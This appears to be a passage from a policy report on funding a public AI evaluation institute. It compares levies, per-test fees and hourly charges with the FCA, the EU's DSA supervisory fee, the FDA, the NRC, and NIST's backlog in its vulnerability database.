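Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates businesses from banks to funeral planners, so it uses many bases. The FCA (2026) needs £788.9 million for 2026/27. Penalties that it kept from the previous year cover £72.4 million, and firms pay the remaining £716.5 million. The FCA sorts firms into "fee-blocks" by type of business and gives each block a share of its costs. For most blocks it then calculates a rate:

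rate = costs of the block ÷ total base of the firms in it

Banks pay on a base that is broadly the size of their deposits. Their block has costs of £102.7 million and a total base of about £4,200 billion, so they pay roughly £24 for every £1 million. A bank with a base of £100 billion would owe about £2.4 million before any rebate from penalties. Fund managers pay according to the amount they manage, and financial advisers according to their income. Many small firms pay only a minimum charge of £2,200.

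The FCA can also charge one group for an unusual expense. In 2025/26 it collected £6.9 million from 44 motor lenders for a special project, and dropped the charge the next year. An AI institute could do the same if one group of developers created the need for, say, a secure laboratory to test biological models.

The FCA publishes draft rates in a consultation paper each spring (FCA, 2026), and its board approves the final ones. This gives the FCA more freedom than the PCAOB has, but firms have less assurance that anyone is checking its costs. One trade body complained in 2026 that information about the FCA's spending was fragmented, and asked whether some groups of firms were subsidising others.

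The third levy pays for the European Commission's supervision of the largest online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The class consists of services that the Commission has designated because they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them by number of users, adjusted for how long each service has been in the class. According to the European Commission (2023), no provider can owe more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. In simplified form:

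charge = the smaller of (estimated costs × share of users) and (0.05% × worldwide net income)

A provider with a profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and a provider with a loss would pay nothing.

The European Commission levied €54.8 million in 2025 to cover its costs in 2026, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Costs are hard to estimate in advance. The Commission had collected €58.2 million for 2025 but spent only €42.6 million on the work the levy covers, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. It will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. An AI institute that was slow to hire could easily build up a surplus too, and developers would want to know in advance whether they would get the money back.

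OpenAI joined this class in August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Its contribution will pay for supervising matters such as illegal content and the protection of children, but not for testing whether its models can help someone make a weapon.

### Why an EU court annulled two bills

On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on how much Meta and TikTok owed for 2023. The companies had complained that the method was flawed and the charges disproportionate, but the court agreed with them on a narrower point, set out in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025).

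Platforms count their users in different ways, so the Commission had made its own estimates with data from two outside firms. The judges accepted this, because the Commission only needed to know how each service compared with the others. But the Commission had put its counting method in an annex to each company's bill. The judges considered the method essential to the charge, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a type of EU regulation that requires consultation with national experts and lets the European Parliament and the member states' governments object.

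They found no error in the duty to pay. They also left the bills in force until the Commission corrected the problem, for at most 12 months after the judgment became final. They did this because immediate refunds could have deprived the Commission of the money it needed to supervise the platforms.

The Commission appealed, filing in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. The 12 months begin only when the judgment is final, so the appeals delayed the deadline. Meanwhile, companies sued over later bills, and by the end of March 2026 the Commission counted eleven pending cases.

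MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the companies object to the user counts and to the use of a whole group's profits to calculate the ceiling. The General Court did not need to rule on the profits question in TikTok's first case, so the most important dispute about the formula may still be unresolved. Even so, every provider paid its 2025 bill on time. A levy can evidently survive years of litigation, but an AI institute would be safer if the law itself or a formal regulation set the rule for measuring the base.

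### Why not charge developers on their profits?

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing. A 0.1% levy on revenue would have raised $17 million from that quarter, but a levy on operating profit would have raised nothing.

The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for the loss. Under a levy on profit, a developer could therefore owe less for testing because it had bought more computing power, which it might well use to build the next model that needs testing. Net income would be an even less suitable basis for a levy. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes that is unrelated to how dangerous its models are.

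The DSA's ceiling would cause the same problem even if the base were revenue. A levy limited to 0.05% of net income could raise $100 million only if the paying companies had combined profits of at least $200 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024, so it could have paid about half of the $100 million. When Meta first sued, it complained that loss-making platforms paid nothing and left others with a disproportionate share.

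Revenue is also a flawed basis for a levy. Most of Google's revenue comes from advertising, so a levy on total revenue would charge it heavily for a business that has little to do with frontier models. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but Google's accountants would have to decide how much of a search advertisement's price was due to AI. A levy based on the previous year's revenue would also undercharge companies that are growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so such a levy would have charged it about a twelfth as much as one based on current revenue.

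A levy based on user numbers works tolerably for social networks but poorly for AI. A developer that sells its models to other companies may not know how many people use them, and a model with few users can still be dangerous. Computing power is more closely related to the need for testing, but developers often keep secret how much they use, and a company that trained efficiently could pay a very small levy on a very capable model.

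Kalkar and colleagues suggest accounting for expected workload by placing model families in bands, based on factors such as the complexity of the assessment and how much a model has changed. The bands would match costs better than revenue does, but they would give developers a reason to describe a major new model as a small update. Revenue from AI products, with a minimum payment for every developer in the class, is probably the best base available. The institute could still use the bands to plan its work.

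### Is a levy a tax?

A fee normally pays for something the payer receives, while a tax raises money for public purposes. A levy for AI testing has features of both. Developers benefit when testers find flaws in their safeguards, but most of the benefit goes to the public, and a developer would owe the levy even in a year when nobody tested its models.

The distinction matters because only a legislature can normally impose a tax. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), a federal agency had used a general law about fees to charge cable companies 30 cents per subscriber each year. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency could charge companies for benefits they received, but could not use that law to make them pay for benefits to the public. Without a new law, an AI levy imposed by the US Commerce Secretary would face the same objection.

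Congress has much more freedom. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the court upheld charges on pipeline operators that paid for a federal safety programme. Congress had ordered the charges and given the Transportation Department enough guidance, so it didn't matter whether they were taxes. Even a lawful levy can be called a tax in political arguments. The law firm King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, as saying that the PCAOB's charge "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it.

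Britain would also need legislation. Parliament gave the FCA the power to charge firms in an Act of 2000, but the UK institute has no statute. In the EU, tax measures generally need the agreement of every member state, while single-market rules such as the DSA need only a majority. The Commission therefore has a strong legal reason to keep the DSA charge close to its costs. The levy covered 92% of its DSA spending in 2025, and the general EU budget paid for work outside the list of chargeable tasks, such as general policy guidance. An AI institute would need similar accounts to separate tests of developers' own models, which developers could hardly object to funding, from work they might refuse to fund, such as advice to the prime minister.

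### What happened to the consumer finance bureau

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how far a public body can rely on money that Congress does not vote on each year. It draws its funding from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a legal maximum, rather than from a levy.

Trade groups for payday lenders argued that this was unconstitutional, because money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court rejected their argument 7–2 in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). It held that a law is an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. Congress does not have to vote on the sum every year, so it could probably give an AI institute permanent access to the proceeds of a levy.

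The bureau won in court but then lost much of its funding. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from about $823 million a year to about $446 million. In November, Justice Department lawyers argued that the bureau could draw on the Federal Reserve's "earnings" only when the central bank made a profit, which it had not been doing. A federal judge rejected this reading at the end of December.

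A careful law could block two of these three routes. It could send the levy to the institute automatically, so that a hostile director could not decline it, and it could name revenue as the base, so that nobody could argue about the meaning of "earnings". But no law can stop a later Congress from reducing or abolishing the levy.

### Would the largest payer control the institute?

A levy class can legally have few members. One FCA fee-block has 12 credit rating agencies, which together pay £1.5 million, about 0.17% of their relevant turnover. Another contains only the Society of Lloyd's, the insurance market. But these blocks provide a tiny part of the FCA's income, whereas Developer A in the example provides 60% of the institute's. A smaller fall in the levy base can also raise the rate. The income of Britain's claims management companies fell by 12.1% in the latest figures, and the FCA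 raised the rate they pay by 17.8%.

Under a levy, Developer A could not legally withhold its payment because it disliked a test result, which is the main advantage over an opt-in charge like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes. But A could still sue, lobby for a lower rate or threaten to leave the market, and the institute's managers would know how much its departure would cost.

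A reserve would reduce this pressure. With $60 million in reserve, the institute could replace A's contribution for a year while the government changed the formula. Kalkar and colleagues also want companies to pay in advance, and they want the law to specify what happens to unused money and what happens if a payer becomes insolvent. They want a publicly accountable body to approve the budget and the charges. That body should be able to reject wasteful spending but not choose which models to test, because otherwise the levy would only move political pressure to a different office.

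The government could also spread the charge more widely. Kalkar and colleagues want companies that use AI in their own businesses to contribute as the market for evaluations grows. With thousands of payers, the institute would not depend much on any one company. But a hospital or a bank would pay for tests of dangers it did not create, and the institute would spend more on collecting the money.

Developers may pass the cost on to customers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers should bear it because they create the risks, know most about them and profit from the products, but a government can't easily stop them from raising prices. The sums are small, though, since a 0.1% levy on a $20 monthly subscription is two cents.

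### Open-weight and foreign developers

A levy on revenue works badly for open-weight models because anybody can download and run them without paying the developer. A government could charge the cloud companies that sell access to these models, but this would miss people who run them on their own computers. Without such a charge, the developers of closed models would pay to test their competitors' free ones, and they would complain. General taxation is therefore a good way to fund tests of open-weight models.

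Foreign companies are easier to charge if they sell in the country. The DSA applies to platforms because of their users in the EU, and the Commission bills TikTok through its Irish company. According to Peers, nearly half of the companies with designated services are from outside the United States, which makes it harder to describe the charge as an attack on American business. A British levy on frontier developers would be more open to that criticism, because it would fall almost entirely on American companies. Those companies also decide whether the UK institute sees their unreleased models. However, a developer that refused a test would still owe the same levy, so it would save no money by refusing.

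Several countries could also charge the same developer. If ten governments each imposed a levy of 0.1% on worldwide revenue, the developer would pay 1%. Governments could avoid this by taxing only revenue earned in their own markets, but a small country would then need a much higher rate to support a capable institute. If developers earned $1 billion in a country and its institute cost $20 million, the levy would have to be 2%, twenty times the rate in the first example.

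The most detailed proposal for a compulsory AI levy is the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues proposed in November 2026. It would mainly pay private assessors, with smaller amounts for shared testing methods and for supervising the system. They discuss who should control the money in much more detail than how much each company should owe, and they give no rate or total budget. To support a public institute, legislators would have to add its payroll and computing costs to the fund's permitted uses.

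## Could it charge for each evaluation?

Most of an institute's costs are fixed, so a price per test is hard to set and risky to rely on. Charging for each evaluation does look fairer than a levy, because the developer that uses the testers' time pays for it.

### What the American bills would allow

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act has the broadest fee clause of the three House texts. It would let the US centre's director collect "reasonable fees" from licensed IVOs and from large frontier developers, which it defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The director would have to set the fees by rule, which in the US means publishing a proposal and considering public comments. The fees could recover the centre's costs but not exceed them.

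The fees would go into a separate Treasury account. The director could spend them without waiting for Congress to appropriate them, and could carry over whatever remained at the end of the year. A government shutdown would therefore not stop the centre from using fees it had already collected.

The clause doesn't tie a fee to any particular service, so the director could charge per test, per licence or per year. Fees can cover the cost of all 27 of the centre's duties, so a developer could pay for a list of occupations that need AI training, or for tests of a Chinese competitor's model. Developers would probably object to both during the public comment period.

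The draft also authorises $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the fee power as additional to that sum. But the draft caps the fees at the centre's costs, not at the costs left after Congress has paid its share. Read literally, a centre that cost $100 million and received $100 million from Congress could charge developers another $100 million. A small change to the wording would fix this. Appropriators who see fees coming in may also decide that the centre needs less public money, which is harder to prevent through legislation.

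Timing is a further problem, because making the fee rule could easily take up the first of the centre's three years.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the same draft, but the Act's fee clause is much narrower. Under Obernolte's text, large frontier developers would file a yearly statement of their owners, offices and contacts, and pay enough to cover the cost of running a register of these companies. A developer that had not filed and paid could not lawfully develop or operate a frontier model, and would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. The fee would be compulsory, but it would fund only the register and not the licensing of IVOs, which would need far more skilled staff.

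The bill doesn't create a separate account for the fees either. American agencies must normally pay their receipts into the Treasury's general fund unless a law lets them keep the money, so the new Under Secretary might collect the fees and still have to ask Congress for a budget.

The third text, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has no fee clause. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) leaves the centre dependent on appropriations. Before approving the bill, the committee added work on standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI that conducts AI research, but it added no money for any of this.

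*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### Can the European Commission charge?

In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act to make the Commission responsible for assessing certain AI systems before they go on sale. The change covers systems that the AI Office supervises and for which the Act requires an outside assessment, as it does for some biometric identification systems.

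The recital that gives the Commission this job doesn't mention payment, but the Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, did. Under the proposal, the company that applied for an assessment would pay the Commission's fee, and if the Commission passed the work to a private assessor, the company would pay the assessor directly. The proposal is better evidence of what the Commission wanted than of what the final law allows. Still, the idea is reasonable, because a company that can't sell its product without an assessment has a clear reason to pay for one.

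Such a charge would do little to fund frontier testing. It would cover assessments of AI systems with particular high-risk uses, whereas the AI Office evaluates the general-purpose models underneath them for catastrophic dangers. The income would also come late, because the rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

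The AI Office depends on the EU budget for its other work. The amended Act urges the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent technical staff, but leaves the amounts to the usual budget process. Fines under the new enforcement rules go to the EU's general budget, which is sensible because an office that kept its fines would have a financial incentive to find violations.

### The price of a test

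Suppose a hypothetical institute has fixed costs of $60 million a year for staff, secure facilities and software, and spends another $1 million on each test. If fees have to cover everything, the fee is:

fee per test = $60 million ÷ number of tests + $1 million

| Tests in the year | Total cost | Fee that covers it | Result if the fee was fixed at $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $100 million | $2.5 million | breaks even |
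| 30 | $90 million | $3 million | $15 million short |
| 20 | $80 million | $4 million | $30 million short |
| 10 | $70 million | $7 million | $45 million short |

An institute that expects to test 40 models will set its fee at $2.5 million. If only 20 arrive, its income falls by half but its costs fall by only a fifth. To close the $30 million gap that year, it would have to cut half its fixed costs, mostly by dismissing testers, and it would then be unable to test 40 models the following year. If it raises the fee to $4 million instead, some developers may stop coming, and the fee would have to rise again for the rest.

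Demand for AI tests is likely to be this uneven because so few companies would be customers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, as saying that the act focuses on a "handful of companies". One merger or delayed training run could mean several fewer tests that year. Politics can also interrupt testing. When the White House withheld American models from British testers for 17 days in September 2026, a UK institute that depended on fees would have lost income while its staff waited.

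An institute could build up a reserve in busy years, as it could under a levy. But cost recovery limits how much it may collect, and a developer that paid $2.5 million for a test costing $1 million would question why it was also paying into a reserve.

### Why voluntary testing can't carry high fees

A drug company pays for a review because it cannot sell the drug without one. A frontier developer in Britain or the United States can release its model without a government evaluation, so it could avoid the fee by declining to be evaluated.

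The largest developers could easily afford a fee for each evaluation. A $4 million fee is about 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a delayed launch or an embarrassing finding would matter far more to such a company. The same fee would be 8% of annual revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, the minimum for a frontier developer under the Great American AI Act. High fees would mostly drive away smaller developers, including some whose work the government has seen least.

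A voluntary fee is still a problem with the largest companies, because it lets them ask for more in return. A developer that lends a model to a public body is doing it a favour. If the developer also pays millions of dollars, it can reasonably expect a say in the timetable, the scope and the form of the report. It may also compare the institute with a private assessor that charges less or asks easier questions.

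Some of the most useful tests have no customer. Nobody would have paid the US centre to evaluate DeepSeek's models, and developers of open-weight models have little reason to buy a test when anyone can download the model. Developing new methods and investigating accidents would also go unfunded. An institute paid per test would have a reason to neglect this work and do many quick evaluations instead, unless the price reflected how thorough each one was.

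These problems become much smaller if taxpayers or a levy cover the fixed $60 million and the fee covers only the extra $1 million per test. The institute then breaks even whether it runs 20 tests or 40, so its survival no longer depends on how much it collects in fees. The fee still discourages developers from asking for needless repeats.

### What drug companies pay for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best-known system of review fees. In the 1980s it had too few reviewers for the applications it received, and companies complained of a "drug lag" behind Europe. A review took more than three years in 1983, according to a 2020 history of American drug regulation by Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim.

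The drug industry had opposed fees because it feared that Congress would cut the FDA's public money by the same amount. It accepted them in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, in return for assurances that the fees would add to public money and that the FDA would work to deadlines. By 1997 the agency aimed to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. It later shortened the standard target to ten months. Companies were paying for a prompt decision, which could be a refusal or a demand for more evidence.

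The money let the FDA hire hundreds of reviewers and work through its backlog. A 2002 Government Accountability Office report found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Approval times had already been falling before 1992, so the fees don't explain the whole drop. But a 2005 study by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues allowed for the earlier trend and still found that the fee programme had made approvals substantially faster. By 2017 a typical review took less than a year.

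The fee for an application with clinical data has also risen, from $100,000 in 1993 to about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Fees from industry now provide nearly half of the FDA's whole budget and about two-thirds of what it spends on human drugs.

However, the FDA now gets most of its prescription drug fees from an annual levy on medicines that companies already sell. The number of applications varies from year to year, and in 2017 Congress changed the formula so that application fees supply only 20% of the total and the levy supplies the other 80%.

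The same split would suit the hypothetical institute. If it planned for 40 tests and a budget of $100 million, it would raise $80 million from annual charges and $20 million from test fees of $500,000 each. If it tested only 20 models, it would lose $10 million in fees but save $20 million in testing costs.

The FDA still needs Congress's permission each year to collect and spend its fees. During the autumn 2025 shutdown, it could spend fees left over from earlier but could not accept new applications that required a payment. The account in the draft Great American AI Act would avoid this problem.

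### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

If developers pay for evaluations, they will want deadlines too, so the effect of deadlines on the FDA's decisions is relevant. In the most cited study of that effect, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA's approvals had bunched up in the weeks just before its deadlines. They then counted how many drugs later ran into trouble, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

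| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The data fit a slight increase in the odds of withdrawal almost as well as a huge one. The comparison also can't rule out that difficult applications take longer to review and so are decided just before the deadline.

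FDA staff replied in the same journal that some of the study's data were wrong, and that they found no significant link after correcting them. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data and maintained that the link held. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Political Science* that decisions again piled up before deadlines and that these late approvals had more safety problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that one reason was that the deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

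Studies that compare drugs approved before and after 1992 are more reassuring. The Government Accountability Office found that 3.10% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, against 3.47% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Berndt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference either. But withdrawals are a crude measure, since a drug can harm many people and stay on the market. In a 2008 study, the economist Mary Olson looked at reports of side effects instead and found more serious reactions to drugs that had been reviewed faster.

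Faster reviews may still have done more good than harm. In a 2005 working paper, Tomas Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that quicker access to new drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved under the fee programme and later withdrawn had cut at most 56,000 years. This is the best argument for the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show that the last-minute decisions were sound. The FDA might have kept most of the benefit by hiring the same number of new reviewers and setting more flexible deadlines.

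The trade-off between delay and safety could be different for AI. Patients who wait a year for a cancer drug may die, whereas a month's delay to a new model usually means lost sales for its developer and some inconvenience for its users. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a model that helps somebody make a pathogen could harm people who never used it. Doctors can also stop prescribing a drug, while no one can recall an open-weight model after its release. These differences support a more cautious deadline than the FDA's, although delaying a model that speeds up medical research would do more harm.

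The evidence is also about deadlines rather than fees themselves, so a tax-funded institute that has to report before a launch date will feel the same pressure. It should be able to say at the deadline that it needs more time or has too little evidence, just as the FDA can decline to approve a drug. That will protect its findings better under a law that delays the launch than under a voluntary arrangement, where the developer can release the model anyway.

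### Paying by the hour

Another way to set a price is to charge by the hour, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when its staff review companies' applications. Congress requires the commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, apart from certain excluded activities.

In the 2025 fiscal year, the standard rate was $318 an hour, so a 10,000-hour review would have cost the applicant $3.18 million. An hourly rate suits work that varies a lot. An AI institute could charge little for checking a small update and much more for a new model that needed weeks of biological and cyber testing, without having to decide in advance what counts as one evaluation.

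But an applicant charged by the hour doesn't know the final bill when it applies, and it pays more if the review is slow. The NRC also charges by the hour for many of the meetings that companies hold with it before they submit a design. An AI developer charged this way might stop telling testers about problems early, when testers most need to hear about them.

These costs are hardest on new companies that have no reactor in operation and no income from selling power. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress ordered a lower rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs. Their rate now excludes most of the agency's overheads, and it fell to $148 an hour in October 2025. The same 10,000 hours would then cost $1.48 million, with taxpayers covering the other $1.7 million. Congress evidently decided that charging the full cost was deterring companies it wanted to encourage. As with the $1 million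 fee in the hypothetical example, the applicant pays for the work on its own case and the public pays to keep the agency running.

Like the FDA, the NRC doesn't depend mainly on charges for reviews. Roughly three-quarters of its fee income comes from annual charges, which are more than $5 million for each operating power reactor. Neither agency is evidence that an institute could fund itself from payments for individual tests.

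### When the payer becomes the customer

A developer that pays a public institute has less influence than one that hires a private assessor under an issuer-pays arrangement, because it can't take its business to another government. Its influence also works more slowly. Congress authorizes the FDA to charge drug fees for five years at a time, and the current authorization expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its deadlines and other goals with the industry, then sends the agreement to Congress. If Congress failed to renew the fees, the agency would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers. The companies' priorities can therefore become the agency's without bribes or threats.

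An AI institute could take the companies out of that negotiation. A legislature could set the deadlines itself or leave them to a body that also hears from outside scientists and the public. Developers could still comment, as they could on the fee rule in the Great American AI Act.

A fixed schedule of fees would prevent the institute from rewarding a friendly company with a discount. Each developer would pay the published price before testing began, with no refund for a bad or late result. A single price would fit some tests badly, so a few price bands based on the kinds of danger to be tested would be fairer. They would also be more predictable than an hourly bill.

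Mandatory testing would protect the institute more than any fee schedule, because developers couldn't punish it by declining to be tested. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill that would put testing in the Energy Department, would make it mandatory. The FRONTIER Act would instead require assessments by private firms. A mistake in a mandatory test would also do more harm to the developer, so companies would have a stronger reason to lobby over deadlines and methods.

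The most dependable safeguard is a base budget that doesn't come from the companies being tested. American law gives the FDA a version of this by letting it collect drug fees only if public spending on drug reviews stays above a minimum that rises with inflation. This strongly deters Congress from replacing taxes with fees, because a deep cut in public spending would stop the fees too. But a legislature determined to weaken an AI institute could use the same rule to cut off both sources of money at once. A separate levy that continued when public money fell would be safer.

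With the base funding in place, the size of the fee largely determines how much power a customer has over the institute. Suppose one developer accounts for 12 of the hypothetical institute's 40 tests. At $2.5 million a test, losing that developer would reduce income by $30 million but costs by only $12 million, leaving a shortfall of $18 million. At $1 million a test, income and costs would both fall by $12 million, so the director could let the developer go without creating a shortfall.

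## What happens when demand for evidence exceeds capacity?

An institute that depends on fees runs short of money when too few developers request tests. An institute with secure funding is more likely to have too many requests. Suppose it can do 40 evaluations a year, receives 60 requests, and handles them in order of arrival.

| End of year | Requests so far | Evaluations so far | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
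|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 6 months |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 12 months |
| 3 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 18 months |

The wait in years is the number of requests in the queue divided by the number of evaluations the institute can do each year. A developer that releases a model every two months could release six more before the testers reached one it submitted at the end of the second year. The staff would be as busy as ever, but many of their findings would describe products that customers had already replaced.

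Clearing a backlog takes more capacity than keeping up with new requests. If the institute grew to 60 evaluations a year at the start of the third year, the queue would stop growing but would still hold 40 requests. To clear it within a year, the institute would need to do 100 evaluations, two and a half times its original capacity. The year after that it would need to do only 60, and many of the new testers would have no work.

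Even an institute with enough capacity for the whole year can fall behind in a busy month. At 40 evaluations a year, it can finish three or four a month. If developers offer eight models in September and each is available for testing for 30 days, about half will go untested, even if the institute has spare capacity in November.

### The pressure on AI testers in 2026

The UK institute averages about one model a month, or about 12 a year. If five leading developers each released a model every two months, they would produce 30 a year, and updates would add to that. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluation applies only to the version tested, so a developer that deploys an updated model needs a new review. They also say that a finding about one use should not automatically carry over to another. Both rules are sensible, but an institute that followed them strictly would need to do new evaluations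 for as long as models and their uses kept changing.

Testers also have little time. They get at most 30 days under the American voluntary framework, and private evaluators often get less. Testing capacity can fall suddenly while releases continue, as it did when the UK institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests in August 2026.

State laws will soon create competing demand for the same experts. The schemes in Connecticut, Illinois and California take effect between October 2027 and January 2029, and Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary licence. Much of this work is checking documents rather than testing models, but it still needs people who understand frontier developers.

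The FRONTIER Act would also put government under time pressure by giving the new Under Secretary 180 days to write the rules on safety frameworks and licensing. In the same period, the Under Secretary would have to define what counts as a "substantial" modification to a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers would have to publish a new report on each substantially modified model they deployed, so the definition would partly determine everyone's workload. It would be due before anyone knew how many licensed assessors there would be.

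### Six ways to cope with too much work

An overloaded body can do at least six things, and most bodies combine several of them.

| Response | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Keep a queue | Developers, if they must wait for a result before release; otherwise the public, which uses the product before the result arrives |
| Test only the riskiest models | People harmed by a model that officials wrongly ranked as low-risk |
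| Test each model less deeply | Anyone who relies on a result without knowing how thin the test was |
| Delegate to outside assessors | Whoever pays the assessors, and the institute's experts, who have to check the work |
| Let an expired deadline count as approval | The public, which gets an unexamined product that appears to have official clearance |
| Postpone the law | The people the law should protect, and companies that paid to comply on time |

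Approval by default is more common than it might seem. An American drug company can generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. This rule is tolerable because the agency can still halt the trial later. It would be much worse for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model once its weights are released.

Companies hurt by a backlog complain much more loudly than the public does. A developer losing sales while it waits will call a minister, but someone harmed by a model the institute never tested may not know it was untested. An overloaded institute will therefore be tempted to choose the responses that harm the public most and companies least. The US Food and Drug Administration got the money to clear its backlog of drug applications after the companies in the queue agreed to pay.

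### NIST's vulnerability database

NIST, the parent agency of the US centre, runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. The database copies the record of each newly reported flaw within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record with details such as the flaw's severity and the product versions it affects, which security teams use to decide what to fix first. The analysts generally kept up with new records until 2024.

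Enrichment almost stopped in February 2024, when the contract that supplied the analysts lapsed. *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), by the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, shows that this was avoidable. A larger company had bought the contractor in 2021, which made the contractor ineligible for a renewal reserved for small businesses, and NIST's managers knew this by July 2022. The cybersecurity agency CISA had paid about half of the database's costs in 2023 but did not renew its support for 2024. The official in charge was unwilling to ask for more money because of other priorities. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, and the new analysts finished their training in November.

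NIST had meanwhile promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. That would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, and the inspectors estimated that even a fully trained team doing nothing else could have managed only 5,300. The backlog instead grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. Some urgent work was late too. The inspectors thought one working day was a reasonable time to enrich a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting, and NIST took longer in 34% of the 226 cases they examined.

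CISA began adding its own analysis to records of software flaws in May 2024, but NIST did not use CISA's data until March 2025 because NIST's system could not show that another agency had done the work. The two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of analysis, even though they used the same contractor.

By April 2026 NIST had stopped trying to analyse every reported software flaw. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). NIST (2026) said it had enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and had still fallen further behind. It would now focus on flaws that could do widespread damage, and would no longer routinely calculate a severity score if whoever reported the flaw had supplied one. Most of the old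 backlog went into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to request work on a particular flaw.

Dropping the second severity score probably did users little harm. When the inspectors had two of their own specialists independently score each of 69 flaws, the two scores matched for only eight. The "Not Scheduled" category is harder to defend, because it takes flaws out of the queue without anyone analysing them. *NVD Gives Up* (Jericho, 2026), a scathing history of NIST's broken promises, points to an earlier label, "Deferred", which NIST applied to 94,600 records within about three weeks in 2025. NIST has since reclassified those as records that changed after enrichment, so the total may overstate their importance. But an outsider who saw only the size of the backlog could easily mistake relabelling for progress.

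The number of monthly reports then surged from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig 2026, *Google*). In May the inspectors had projected that the total for 2026 would pass 60,000. By 13 November the security firm VulnCheck had already counted 100,222, while another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150 (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. At its record 2025 pace, NIST would have enriched fewer than half of the new reports. NIST was right to set priorities, but it should have done so two years earlier.

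Users now have to analyse many flaws themselves or buy the analysis, which is easier for a bank than for a small hospital. The inspectors surveyed security professionals who had signed an open letter about the backlog. Three-quarters said they relied on the database less than before, as might be expected of people who had signed the letter, but 80% agreed that it offered data they could not get elsewhere.

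### Europe's medical device assessors

In 2021 the EU began applying stricter rules to medical devices, and manufacturers needed new certificates for many products already on sale. The certificates come from "notified bodies", mostly private firms that governments have approved as assessors, and there were too few of them. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and the assessors had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The transition was due to end in May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices they used every day.

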